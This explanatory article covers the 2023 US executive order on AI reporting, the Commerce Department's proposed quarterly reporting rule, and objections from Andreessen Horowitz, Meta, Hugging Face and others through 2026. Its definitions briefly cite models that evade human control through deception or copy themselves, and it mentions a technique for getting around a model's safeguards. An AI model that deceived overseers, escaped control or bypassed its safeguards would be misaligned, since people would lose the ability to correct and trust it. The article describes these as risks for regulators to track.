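# Why open-weight developers and venture investors opposed federal reporting rules for AI models

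## What did the government ask AI developers to report, and who was covered?

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. One section required companies working on the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of collecting the reports, proposed a rule that would have required them every quarter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to all or part of this approach, as did Meta, which publishes the Llama models, and Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing AI models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

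### Weights, compute and red teams

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts well what comes next. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Other people can build on such a model cheaply, but the developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. In section 4.6 of the order, Biden acknowledged both the benefits and the risks and told the Commerce Department to gather views on models with widely available weights.

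Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find a model's dangerous abilities or make its safeguards fail. For instance, a tester might try to get a model to help with a biological weapon, or see whether it can find and exploit an unknown software flaw.

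### What the order required

The reporting duties are in section 4.2(a) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose them under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

The main duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons,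 one that automates powerful cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still met the definition.

These companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about

- current and planned training, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights from theft;
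- how the model performed in red-team testing, and what they had done to improve the results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in a few named areas, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

A separate requirement covered large computing clusters, the linked machines on which developers train models. Any company or individual that acquired, built or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

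Biden left the exact thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce and set interim figures for the meantime. BIS later kept most of them.

| | EO 14110 (interim) | BIS rule (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with links of over 100 Gbit/s | more than 10^20 operations per second, with links of over 300 Gbit/s, at one site or several |

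The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum throughout.

### The BIS rule, step by step

BIS first collected information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have replaced this one-time survey with regular reporting.

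Any "covered U.S. person" that planned to train a model or acquire a cluster above the relevant threshold had to start by emailing a notice to BIS. Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each covered plans for the six months after its due date. The term "covered U.S. person" included companies and individuals, and BIS noted that an "organized group of persons" might include universities and research centers. The duty to notify depended only on compute, regardless of whether a developer meant to publish the weights or whether anyone had shown the model to be dangerous.

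BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit. Answers to follow-up questions were due in seven days, though a company could ask for more time on these.

The questions had to address the order's three topics, but BIS wrote that they "may not be limited to" the topics it listed. It also listed a fourth topic, which covered other information on safety and reliability, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS attributed this topic to the order too, but section 4.2(a) contains no such item. The rule set precise deadlines, but a company could not tell from it everything it would be asked.

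A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this to BIS each quarter, and could stop only after seven consecutive quarters of "no applicable activities." Each confirmation needed only one line.

BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It put the number of companies then exceeding the thresholds for models and clusters at between zero and 15, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". For 15 companies, the burden would average about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS did not break down the 5,000-hour total, and a close estimate seems hard to make when the list of questions is open-ended. Based on the company count, the Commerce Department certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities. BIS expected more companies to be covered over time, and noted that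 the Secretary could limit this growth by updating the thresholds.

The rule required only reports. It did not require a license or ban any model or release, open or closed. After sending its notice, a developer did not need BIS's approval to train a model or publish its weights. BIS would have treated the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, described the rule as a dry procedural measure that asked companies for little more than an email or two every few months. That seems to understate the burden, given the questions that followed the email. Bullock also considered the rule an important first step in regulating frontier models, because BIS would learn what to ask for and how to interpret the answers. Companies already shared some safety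 information voluntarily, but they could choose what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would have made those choices, and companies that failed to comply would have faced civil and criminal penalties.

### Which models crossed the threshold

A standard rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from two numbers that developers of open-weight models often publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

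A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is six operations per parameter per token. (BIS counted in the same way: a multiplication followed by an addition was two operations.)

Take Llama 3.1 405B, the large open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

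6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, lists the same figure, which is a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10^26. So one of the largest open-weight models available when BIS published its proposal would not have triggered a report. Meta could still have had to file if it planned a bigger training run or owned a large enough cluster.

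The number of models now above 10^26 is harder to establish because developers usually keep their training compute secret. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and put only two of them above 10^26: Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It gave no figure for several others. Since then Epoch AI has put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, wrote in May that "only a handful" of models were above the threshold, relying on Epoch AI's 2025 data.

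Forecasts from 2025 are higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of around 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

A disclosure from Anthropic suggests a number toward the lower end. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released this year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes, and BIS would have counted those too. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thought the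 statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models being over the line. A fair guess for the end of 2026 is 10 to 30 models, probably nearer to 10. The number of companies behind them must be smaller, since several have more than one model on the list.

### Was the Defense Production Act a sound basis?

One of the most common criticisms of EO 14110 was that Biden had no authority to demand these reports. Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, and the government relied instead on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. In the months after Biden signed the order, prominent Republican officials argued that this use of the act stretched it too far, and there was wide talk of a lawsuit.

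Critics based their case on the act's purpose. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the BIS rule that the act is an emergency law, and that the government should not use it outside an emergency for purposes unrelated to defense production. Past practice gives the critics some support. Bullock recounts that BIS and its predecessors had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of a particular industry, each ending in a written assessment. One of these, in 1994, was on artificial intelligence. The new rule had no end date and did not end in a written assessment. The worry also predates 2023. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on American businesses.

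Bullock replies that the statute's text does not contain the limits the critics want. The act does not require a survey to be a single event. Congress has also widened the definition of "national defense" over the years to cover homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the act well beyond arms production, for example to supply natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. BIS added the more traditional argument that makers of military equipment and security software were going to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure.

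Bullock's argument seems stronger on the text of the act. BIS's case is probably weakest on the open-ended list of questions, because the less a question relates to defense, even broadly defined, the harder it is to call the answer "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. But no court ruled on the matter. A challenge would most likely have had to come from a company that the rule covered, and the leading developers showed no interest in bringing one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of four times and to allow more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted standardized questions and limits on how the government could use the answers.

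### Revocation

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rule was still a proposal. BIS might have had the authority to continue, since it had cited the Defense Production Act and an older order delegating the president's powers under that act, but the instruction to collect the reports was gone and BIS did not proceed. As of May 2026, according to Sexton, the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models. Members of Congress used the same threshold of 10^26 operations again in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*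 (2026).

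## What did Andreessen Horowitz object to, and what did it propose instead?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in 2009, is one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. The firm told the federal government in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) that it was a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. Its position on reporting has changed considerably. It first criticized the definition and the threshold in EO 14110, then gave the repeal of the order as a reason to back Trump, and by the end of 2025 was asking Congress for a disclosure law of its own design. Much of what it published in between discussed AI regulation in general without mentioning reporting.

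### The letter to Biden and the compute threshold

On November 3, 2023, four days after Biden signed the order, the firm published a letter to him. The signatories included Andreessen, Horowitz, Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the game programmer John Carmack. They objected that the order defined a dual-use foundation model too broadly and feared that small companies would face duties meant for the largest ones.

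They had a point about the wording, because the definition's minimum size was within reach of a well-funded startup and its clause on models that are easy to modify fits many open-weight ones. But developers had to report a model only if it also crossed the compute threshold, and BIS later counted at most 15 companies above its thresholds. So the fear makes most sense as a worry about how a later Secretary of Commerce might use the broad definition and the power to change the threshold.

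Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, researchers with no stake in the matter, were calmer. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they judged the order good news for openness on paper but warned that much would depend on the details.

Advocates of AI safety rules often point out that nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers. The letter's signatories told Biden that recent advances had solved this problem, which was false, as Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later conceded. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about small companies, but the firm had made the same claim to the UK Parliament, and the claim was one of the firm's reasons for thinking open models safe.

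The Press Herald reported in the week after the order that many investors thought Google, Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed regulation because newer companies would then find it harder to compete. Horowitz made a similar argument when he visited Washington at the start of 2024, telling Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. He said this included the order's approach to open-source software, although on open models the order called only for a study and recommendations.

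In the same interview Horowitz criticized the reporting duty most directly, saying that a threshold in FLOP is too difficult to enforce. Axios did not record his reasons, but the obvious one is that a government cannot see how many operations a company has used and has to take the company's word. Most reporting laws have this problem and rely on penalties for lying. The order also provided a partial check by requiring owners of large clusters to report them. An official who knows a cluster's speed and how long a training run lasted can work out the most compute the run could have used. The objection seems stronger for a developer that trains in secret or abroad than for the handful of well-known American companies that BIS had in mind.

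Horowitz suggested using a digital key, checked by thousands of independent validators, to show whether a piece of content was authentic, so that nobody would have to trust one company or administration. This might help people spot a fake video, but the government could not use it to learn that a company was about to train a more dangerous model.

He also blamed the firm for taking too little part in the first round of the debate and said it was preparing to make political donations.

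### Little Tech, Trump and Microsoft

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on July 5, 2024, set out the firm's political program. It called startups "Little Tech", to distinguish them from large established companies, and described bad government policy as the greatest threat to them. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who supported startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party or any other issue.

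The agenda has one line on AI regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz accused regulators of using investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble the blockchain industry, and wrote that agencies were getting the go-ahead to do the same to AI. They did not mention EO 14110, reporting or compute thresholds. Elsewhere, the agenda mentions AI only as something to encourage in manufacturing and defense. Their general theory of incumbents does bear on reporting. It holds that a successful company gets the government to build a wall of regulations that no startup can climb. They did not discuss whether a reporting rule for 15 companies is such a wall.

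Later that month the founders recorded a 90-minute podcast to explain why they were backing Trump. According to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, their three main reasons were taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen called Biden's proposed tax on unrealized capital gains the final straw. The founders also read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and said they had discussed the subject with Trump over dinner.

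Andreessen said the order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies. Hetzner describes the firm's founders as alarmed that the order would regulate who could operate the largest supercomputers. But the order only required owners of large clusters to report them.

Horowitz objected to the thinking behind the order. He said officials believed that only a few companies would ever deploy large models, and seemed never to have heard of distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. He compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that drives 500 miles an hour. He thought regulation should wait until something happened that required it.

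The point about distillation is a good one, but it conflicts with the 2023 letter, whose signatories had complained that the rules were already too broad. If a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability, a compute threshold will miss some capable models, which is a reason for broader rules or a different kind of rule.

On the podcast, Andreessen said the founders had warned the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, might end in banning kinds of mathematics. By his account, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of math that was leading in a bad direction. He presented this as a verbatim quote and said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret. In December 2024 he told the story again on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly*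 and added that officials had advised the firm not to fund AI startups at all.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this account. Horowitz said on the July podcast that he and Andreessen had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, but Hetzner does not name the official who made the remark. American law has kept much nuclear weapons research secret since the 1940s, so an official could well have brought up the precedent. A serious plan to classify the mathematics of AI is much less plausible, since universities teach most of it to undergraduates. The reporting section of EO 14110 gave the government no power to classify anything. Even if Andreessen's memory is accurate, the remark is evidence of one official's attitude and a reason to worry about later measures, but it is weak evidence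 about the burden of filing a report.

Four days before the presidential election, the firm's founders published a joint statement with Microsoft's two most senior executives, Nadella and Smith, even though Microsoft was one of the incumbents considered a threat to Little Tech. *AI for startups* called for rules that focus on the application and misuse of the technology, and only where the benefits exceed the costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to startups. It also called for regulators to protect open-source AI. BIS had published its proposed rule less than two months earlier, but the statement did not mention it or reporting of any kind. It is not clear that a cost-benefit test would have ruled out the BIS proposal, since the work was unlikely to fall on ordinary startups.

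### "Regulate use, not development"

In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Colin McCune, its head of government affairs, propose that the government regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Under their approach, if someone used a model to commit fraud, prosecutors would charge them with fraud. A company whose hiring software discriminated would answer under civil rights law.

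Punishing misuse is a sensible approach to most everyday harms. The laws already exist, and they hold the person who did the harm responsible. It also suits open-weight developers, who cannot know what strangers will do with a model they have downloaded. It works less well for the rare, very large harms that EO 14110 was written for. A prosecution after a biological attack comes too late to help the victims, and the attacker could never compensate them. Reporting was meant to give the government some warning before anybody used the model, which punishing misuse cannot do.

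The firm went some way toward meeting this point in December 2025, when it published a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The roadmap has nine parts. The first is the familiar one about punishing harmful uses, but elsewhere the firm says that Congress should take the lead in regulating model development, while states police harmful use within their borders. That is some distance from leaving development alone. The firm also supports a national transparency standard, under which the developer of a base model (one that others build products on) would disclose

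- who built the model;
- when it was released, and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

The list omits safety test results, training plans, and the measures a company takes to protect its weights, which are the three main topics in EO 14110. Developers tend to publish the five facts it does include anyway. Meta's public documentation for Llama 3.1 405B gave all five in 2024, though no law required it.

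The firm offers two reasons for keeping the list short. The first is that startups cannot absorb compliance work as easily as large companies can. The firm quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, who wrote that "paperwork favors the powerful". The second is that a law forcing companies to disclose information may be unconstitutional if the information is not factual, is controversial, or is too burdensome to provide. Neither reason really explains why the list leaves out test results. A test score is as factual as a release date, and the firm would exempt less powerful models, which removes most of the burden on startups.

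The firm's position is better explained by its purpose, which is to help people choose a product. It compares its "AI model facts" to a nutrition label. The security of a model's weights matters little to that choice, because the customer isn't the one harmed if a foreign government steals them. The order's reports were for officials worried about harm to everybody else. The firm and the order's supporters therefore disagree mainly about who needs the information and why, and less about how much a company should disclose.

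To exempt less powerful models, Congress would need a way to measure how powerful a model is, and Andreessen Horowitz does not propose one. The firm dismissed a compute threshold as unenforceable in 2024, so it would need to either accept one or find a substitute.

In another part of the roadmap, the firm suggests that a technical federal office could identify, test and benchmark models' dangerous capabilities in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, or evading human control. This is a concession, and in one respect it improves on company reports, because the government would not have to rely on developers to evaluate their own models. But the firm does not say whether developers would have to give the office a model, or when. If the office had to wait for an open-weight model's release, it could start testing only once everyone else could download the model too.

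The firm's argument that AI adds no net cyber risk, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike, has held up less well. In April 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical bugs and 141 important ones in a single Microsoft product, SharePoint, according to ProPublica reporting republished by Techdirt. The model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, even though the company had early access and about 50 full-time staff on the job. In mid-May, Microsoft engineers were working through the flaws the model had found in the company's code. Attackers with a similar model could exploit any that were not yet fixed.

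### Lobbying and Leading the Future

The donations Horowitz mentioned in 2024 have since become large. Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Filings released in April 2026 showed that the firm's two founders had given it $25 million, bringing its funds to more than $51 million ahead of the November midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

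The firm's influence comes from more than money. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile survey of the firm's investments for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Johnston (2026) notes that former partners have taken key government posts. Johnston also credits the firm with successfully pushing for an executive order against state AI laws.

State laws have been the super PAC's main target too. One of its first campaigns was against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. The committee's leaders called the bill part of a patchwork that would slow American progress and asked for one national framework, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. This is consistent with the roadmap. So not all of the super PAC's money is spending against federal reporting, though a national framework on the firm's terms would require much less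 than EO 14110 did.

### What the government ordered in June 2026

Trump had repealed Biden's order as promised, but in June 2026 his administration restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Accounts of the restrictions vary, partly because the two cases differed.

On June 12 the government sent Anthropic a binding export control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

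Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

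Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and said publicly that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. After more testing and meetings, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

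Whether the company needed permission is disputed. A source told Axios that the administration had given its approval. A White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to an executive order of June 2 that rules out mandatory licensing. The official is formally right, but a company that had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. Either way, these measures went further than the BIS rule, which would have required only reports.

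### The charge of self-interest

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that the events of June 2026 exposed Andreessen and Horowitz's motives. He says they accused Biden of planning to hold back powerful models, then said nothing when Trump did it. He also finds it hard to take Andreessen seriously as a champion of small companies because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

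Masnick thinks the founders' real aim was access. He quotes them on the podcast complaining that Biden would not meet them and recalling a three-hour dinner with Trump. He also quotes Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, who told an interviewer that Silicon Valley was upset with Biden "because Biden didn't return their calls". This part of his argument is weak. Calacanis does not work for the firm and was talking about the industry in general, and people who resent being ignored can still believe what they say about policy.

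The financial interests do not all favor the same policy. Meta gains from light rules on open models. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, which would gain from rules that keep competitors out, and in xAI, whose largest Grok models are above the compute threshold. The firm therefore had money in a company that the BIS rule would probably have covered, as well as in many that it would not. These interests are a good reason to check the firm's claims about burdens on startups against other evidence, but they do not make the claims false.

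The silence is more revealing, though it was not complete. Coinlive, in a report that also covers the directive to Anthropic, describes an ironic post by Andreessen about the order and safety that regulation could bring, along with a large compliance industry. He drew no single conclusion in the post. He had used very different language about Biden's reporting rule, and the contrast is hard to explain on policy grounds alone.

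The firm has been more willing to speak up for open models. In July 2026 it signed a letter defending open-source AI, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others (Techmeme, *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, and others sign a letter defending open-source AI*). The White House has since written a framework for testing new models before release, which it does not plan to publish and which reportedly excludes open models. Masnick asks how the firm can reconcile secret rules with its concern for startups. One possible answer is that the exclusion gives the firm what it has asked for most consistently since 2023.

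Neither Horowitz nor the firm appears to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill on transparency and audits for frontier developers. Supporters quoted by the Office of Congressman Obernolte say the bill spares smaller innovators and replaces a patchwork of state laws, which is in line with the firm's roadmap. But the bill also requires independent assessments, which the firm's five facts do not include.

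## What did Meta and Hugging Face object to?

Meta and Hugging Face both wanted developers to remain free to publish model weights. Meta could expect to file reports under EO 14110 because it trains very large models on its own computing clusters. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have trained, and neither the order nor the BIS rule required hosts to report.

The most detailed record of their views is a pair of comments filed in early 2024 with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the study of open models Biden had ordered. One of NTIA's questions was whether a threshold of 10^26 operations was a useful way to limit risk in the long term. Hugging Face (2024) also commented on the BIS rule later that year, but neither the text of that comment nor any filing by Meta was available, so it is unclear what either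 company thought of quarterly notices or the 30-day deadline.

### Meta: no limits on release, and no binding law yet

Meta (2024) spent much of its comment arguing against restrictions on publishing weights, which the order did not impose. It warned that if American companies could not publish their models, developers in other countries would supply them instead. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, made the same point in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). Meta also cited the export controls on encryption in early web browsers, many of which the government later rolled back.

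Meta was much more supportive of the rest of the order. None of its seven recommendations was to drop the reporting duty, and one was to properly fund the work under the order, especially the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Meta also said it already did some of what companies would have to report on. It had tested whether Llama 2 could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and under voluntary commitments to the White House it limited staff access to the weights of unreleased frontier models until it had finished assessing them.

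Meta rejected "hard law at this time". It argued that researchers had not agreed on how to measure many of the risks, so a law requiring particular tests would lock in unreliable ones. Eventually it wanted bipartisan federal legislation based on common standards, partly to avoid conflicting rules across the country. Its objection about measurement is reasonable against a law that specifies which tests a model must pass, but weaker against the order, which for the time being only required companies to report the results of tests they had chosen to run. Reading those results would also have better prepared officials to write the common standards Meta wanted.

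Meta thought red-team testing was useful but should not be compulsory for every foundation model, because it is expensive and its quality depends on the testers' expertise. More than 350 people had worked on red-teaming Llama 2. Meta cited a price of $10,000 to $85,000 for a conventional red-team security test, and testing a large AI model properly must cost far more. But Meta also cited estimates that training a next-generation language model would cost over $1 billion within a few years, and testing is cheap by comparison. The cost objection makes more sense for small developers, but the compute threshold already exempted them.

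Meta objected to using a compute threshold, telling NTIA that compute "is not a useful proxy for risk over time". It argued that compute does not track a model's ability to cause harm beyond what existing technology allows, that smaller models with extra training might be just as dangerous, and that developers would need less and less compute for the same result. It wanted NIST to develop benchmarks instead, but considered it premature to require any specific benchmark, so its preferred alternative did not yet exist in 2024.

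One of Meta's answers helps the case for early reporting. NTIA asked whether a developer could regain control of weights that were already public. Meta answered that a determined and well-resourced opponent could defeat every method Meta knew of, so it concentrated on assessing models before release. If the checks before release matter most, a government has the most reason to ask about them at that stage.

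In its comment, Meta defended a developer's right to decide case by case whether to release a model, and did not promise that its own strongest models would always be open. It wrote that some advanced models should perhaps go to researchers first, and that a company might keep a model closed simply because it had cost so much to train. Meta had already limited access to Audiobox, an audio model that people could have used to impersonate someone's voice, and had not published a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

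### What a trade association asked BIS to change

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) commented on the BIS rule in October 2024. Meta is a member, but the comment gives the association's own view and does not mention Meta.

CCIA supported the purpose of the rule and did not challenge the threshold of 10^26 operations. It had no complaint about open-weight models either. Its requests were practical ones:

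- reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30;
- a short confirmation, in place of a full report, when nothing had changed since the last one;
- a list of activities that do not count as training, and a consistent method for measuring compute;
- a safer way to submit answers than email, and an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records;
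- consultation with industry before BIS wrote or changed its questions.

Each notice under the rule covered plans for the following six months, so reporting twice a year would still have covered the whole year, although BIS would have learned of changes to those plans later. Reporting once a year would have left six months uncovered unless BIS also lengthened the planning period. Reporting twice a year, which Anthropic also asked for, seems like a sensible compromise on frequency.

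CCIA said that BIS's average of 333 hours per company "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no figure of its own. It may well be right, given how open-ended the questions were. Its security argument is stronger. BIS would have held descriptions of how every leading American developer protected its weights, and foreign spies would obviously have wanted to read them.

### Hugging Face: disclosure from more developers, based on other measures

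Like Meta, Hugging Face objected to the compute threshold. It told NTIA that no single variable reliably shows what a model can do, and that any such threshold will shift with time and incentives. It also raised concerns about enforcement and about how to verify the numbers.

Hugging Face's objection reflected a different view of which harms were most urgent. It considered non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures or videos of real people made without their agreement, the most serious and pressing risk of new models. It noted that the most worrying models were far below the proposed threshold, and that a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. That is a good reason not to rely on a compute threshold to address this kind of abuse. But Biden set the threshold with weapons and powerful cyberattacks in mind, and a rule aimed at those can be worth having even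 if it does nothing about fake pornography.

Hugging Face recommended starting with a voluntary reporting system, in which companies would disclose which replicable evaluations they had run instead of their red-team results. Outsiders can repeat a replicable evaluation under the same conditions, while red-team results depend heavily on who took part and what they tried. Hugging Face had good reasons to distrust companies' own numbers, since developers can choose flattering measures, test questions sometimes end up in the training data, and a company may publish scores for a different version of the model from the one it sells.

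BIS would have faced the same problems with confidential reports, since it had no simple way to check them. But replacing red-team results altogether seems like a mistake. A fixed test can miss an attack that an inventive tester would find, and publishing a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge could be dangerous. Officials would learn more from fixed tests and red-team results together than from either alone.

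Hugging Face called for "robust transparency requirements" for all commercial products, with extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that use a great deal of cloud computing because of their size or number of users. Under this proposal, a startup selling access to a small model would have had to disclose some information, which EO 14110 did not require. In this respect, Hugging Face wanted a broader requirement than Biden did, a position very different from Andreessen Horowitz's.

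The two companies also disagreed about European regulation. Meta accused the European Union of regulating AI before understanding it, while Hugging Face thought the United States could learn from the EU's AI Office, which can decide case by case whether a model poses a systemic risk. Hugging Face suggested a well-funded NIST as the American equivalent.

Hugging Face already requires documentation for anything on its website with more than 10,000 downloads, and it encourages developers to describe their training data, tests and known flaws. This is also a numerical threshold, but it measures how far a model has spread instead of how much computing went into it. Downloads are easy to count, and the rule spares hobbyists whose models hardly anyone uses. But the rule cannot give advance warning, because the count starts only after release.

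Hugging Face pointed to two open, collaborative projects: BigScience, which trained a multilingual language model, and BigCode, which trained a programming model. BigCode published a "governance card" covering its funding, main decisions, handling of security risks and personal data, and pay for data labelers, so some collaborative projects can clearly handle a lot of documentation. Hugging Face was more worried about legal uncertainty in cross-border research, including which contributor is liable for what. It also said that responsible open projects take longer to reproduce a closed model because they deal with legal and ethical problems before release. Neither point is evidence that a reporting duty for the very largest models would have stopped such a project.

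### Mozilla: support for openness, and more questions

Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked BIS what an American who worked on an open-source project in their spare time would have to do if the project crossed the threshold. Such a project may have no owner and may have contributors in many countries, and the American might not know who had started it or what was planned next.

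The rule did not say who must report when volunteers help train a model. The question was fair, since the rule covered an "organized group of persons". The situation would be rare, because somebody has to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and the funder is usually easy to identify. BIS could probably have solved the problem by making whoever controls the training run responsible for the report and stating that volunteers are not.

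Mozilla also wanted BIS to explain when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since a startup may have ambitions but no money to carry them out. It asked BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months, which it expected would keep the rule focused on frontier models and smaller developers outside it. By contrast, Meta's prediction that dangerous models would need less compute supports a lower threshold, so openness advocates did not all want the threshold to move in the same direction.

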